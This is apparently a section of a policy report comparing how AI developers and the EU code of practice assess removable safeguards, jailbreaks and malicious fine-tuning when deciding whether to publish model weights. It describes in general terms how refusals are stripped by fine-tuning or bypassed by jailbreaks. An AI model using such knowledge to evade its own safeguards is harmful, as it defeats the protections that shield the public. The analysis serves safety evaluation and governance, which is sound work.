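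Anthropic treats modified weights mainly as a theft problem. At the higher thresholds in its policy, it wants developers to show that attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". When it revised the policy in May 2025, it judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. That is a reason to give S_J more weight than S_F for a closed model. The judgment doesn't cover customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service, and the policy has no rule for them or for open releases.

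| Company | Capability | Safeguards | Fine-tuning by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tests the model before mitigations, sometimes with a refusal-free copy | Tests them under attack, with an example pass mark | Considers it for open weights and fine-tuning services |
| Google DeepMind | Sets danger levels as if there were no mitigations | Tests them under attack and judges the remaining risk | No separate test, but warns that releasing weights may remove safeguards |
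| Anthropic | Sets thresholds by what the model can do | Wants a strong case that they resist jailbreaks | No rule for customers; covers stolen or modified weights at higher thresholds |
| OpenAI | Reports on it separately from safeguards | Reports on them before a release decision | Tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |

Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess a model's capability first and then whether its safeguards would hold, rather than multiplying a safety score by a fixed discount. This order is better because a poor estimate of the safeguards can't hide a dangerous ability.

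Meta's framework does not account for minor fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. Meta presumes that a model with minor changes, including minor fine-tuning, has the same risk rating as the original and needs at least equivalent mitigations. That is reasonable for capability, which a little extra training seldom changes much. But refusals are more fragile. Llama 3 lost resistance to jailbreaks after ordinary training on code, so Meta would need to repeat the attack tests on the new version.

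### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggests it may influence standards elsewhere.

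The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral as signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) have all published the weights of major models, but none of them is on the list. The AI Act's duties still apply to them, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

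According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must compare their estimates of risk with measurable criteria that they set in advance. This is more demanding than a promise to reach an "acceptable" level, since a company can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. How well the criteria cover removable safeguards depends on what the company chooses to measure. A model that fails badly after fine-tuning could still meet a limit on harmful answers from the released version, but it would exceed a limit on what a copy can do once its safeguards are removed.

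The code also requires companies to have independent outside experts evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can show its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To show similar safety, it must point to comparable benchmark results and similar features, such as the model's architecture.

This kind of similarity is weak evidence about removable safeguards. A model that has lost its refusals can have the same architecture as the original and almost the same benchmark results. Matching safety scores wouldn't be enough either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on FAR.AI's plain requests but very differently under attack. A company claiming the exemption should therefore also have to compare its model with the similar one after attacking both.

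### Capability alone or added risk

The documents leave open whether a developer should ever publish the weights of a dangerous model. One view is that a risk assessment should give no credit to safeguards on an open-weight model, because they are easy to remove and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. On this view, the developer should judge the model by what it can do with its safeguards removed. If it could then give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights private, however well the original model refuses.

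This test still leaves room for open models. A model that writes and codes well but knows little about dangerous biology would pass, and a developer could try to produce one by filtering that subject out of the training data. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss passed a test of this kind.

Under the opposing view, a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. Suppose the best open-weight model now available scores 0.50 on a test of dangerous capability once its safeguards are removed, and a new one scores 0.54. A fixed limit of 0.45 would block the new model. But attackers would still have the old one, so blocking the release would deny them only the 0.04 increase, and everyone else would lose the benefits of the better model.

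Google DeepMind reasons this way even about closed models. If other models are as capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". One weakly protected open model can therefore lower the standard for every company that follows. In their gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the related problem that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

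Anthropic has rules that make this buildup of risk harder to overlook, though they don't prevent it. The company promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

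A risk assessment's result also depends on its baseline. When Google DeepMind defines its capability levels for misuse, it compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. It considers other companies' models only later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first baseline stays the same from year to year, while the second becomes more lenient as more capable models appear. If a developer reported both comparisons, readers could see how much of its case depends on what competitors have already released.

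An added-risk comparison can also miss differences in how easy models are to run. A new model might have the same dangerous ability as Kimi K3 but run on a home computer, which K3 is far too large for. Their capability scores would be equal, yet many more people could run the new model without any safeguards. Meta says it may consider costs and barriers such as access to computing power, which would account for some of this difference.

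The case for openness also rests on its benefits. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Fortune (2026). He also presented open models as a way for the United States to compete with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new release adds little risk. That may be true of a model that only matches its Chinese rivals, but a clearly better one might add more risk unless its developer can keep the improvement out of dangerous subjects.

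Another benefit of open models, according to Meta's framework, is that outsiders can inspect them and check the developer's claims. Safety research supports this, since nearly everything researchers know about where refusals arise inside a model comes from studying open weights, as do most tests of defences against fine-tuning. However, much of that work used small models, so it doesn't show that researchers need the weights of the most dangerous ones.

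Neither side has a good way to put benefits and risks on the same scale. Meta admits that it can't easily measure either, and Google DeepMind's exception for open releases leaves the weighing to the company's judgment. This hardly matters when the stripped copy is weak in dangerous subjects, because both approaches allow the release. If the copy is far ahead of anything people can already download, both favour keeping the weights private unless the benefits are enormous. The approaches differ mainly on models that are dangerous but only slightly more so than existing ones.

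### Releasing a model in stages

Tiered release is a compromise between keeping a model closed for good and publishing its weights on the first day. The developer starts with a small group and widens access as evidence builds up. Meta's framework already distinguishes five levels:

1. Internal use by Meta's own staff.
2. Limited access for outsiders whom Meta has vetted.
3. A trial with a small percentage of ordinary users.
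4. Wide release in Meta's products, with the weights kept private.
5. Publication of the weights.

Meta doesn't require every model to go through all five levels in order. A tiered approach would make each level depend on the results of the one before, and could give some people more access than others. Meta wants to let trusted scientists use a model's biological and chemical abilities with fewer restrictions. It may also offer strong hacking abilities to software companies and other defenders first, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

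Delaying the release of a model's weights has value of its own. If rival open models catch up in the meantime, publishing the weights adds less risk than it would have on the first day. And if someone finds a serious jailbreak at any of the first four levels, the developer can fix it or withdraw access.

The last step is different because the developer can't undo it. The earlier levels also provide little evidence about what will happen next. Users who can only send prompts reveal something about S_J but almost nothing about S_F, so spending longer at the fourth level can't replace testing what a fine-tuned copy can do.

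A developer could gather better evidence by adding a level between the fourth and the fifth, at which vetted outsiders try to remove the safeguards through a fine-tuning service. The developer would keep the weights on its own machines, so it could delete any dangerous copy. The test would probably understate the danger, because people with the weights can do more than a fine-tuning service allows, but a bad result would still be a clear reason not to publish the weights.

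Unlike Meta's earlier models, Muse Spark launched in April 2026 without published weights (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that layered mitigations and deployment safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. By August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2.

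The April conclusion can't carry over to that release, because it relied partly on safeguards around the assistant that a downloaded copy may not have. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises the same standards for open and closed models, and the framework requires an updated report if moving from closed to open release materially changes the risk assessment. The most useful figures in such a report would be the dangerous capability of a fine-tuned copy and the safety score after the attack.
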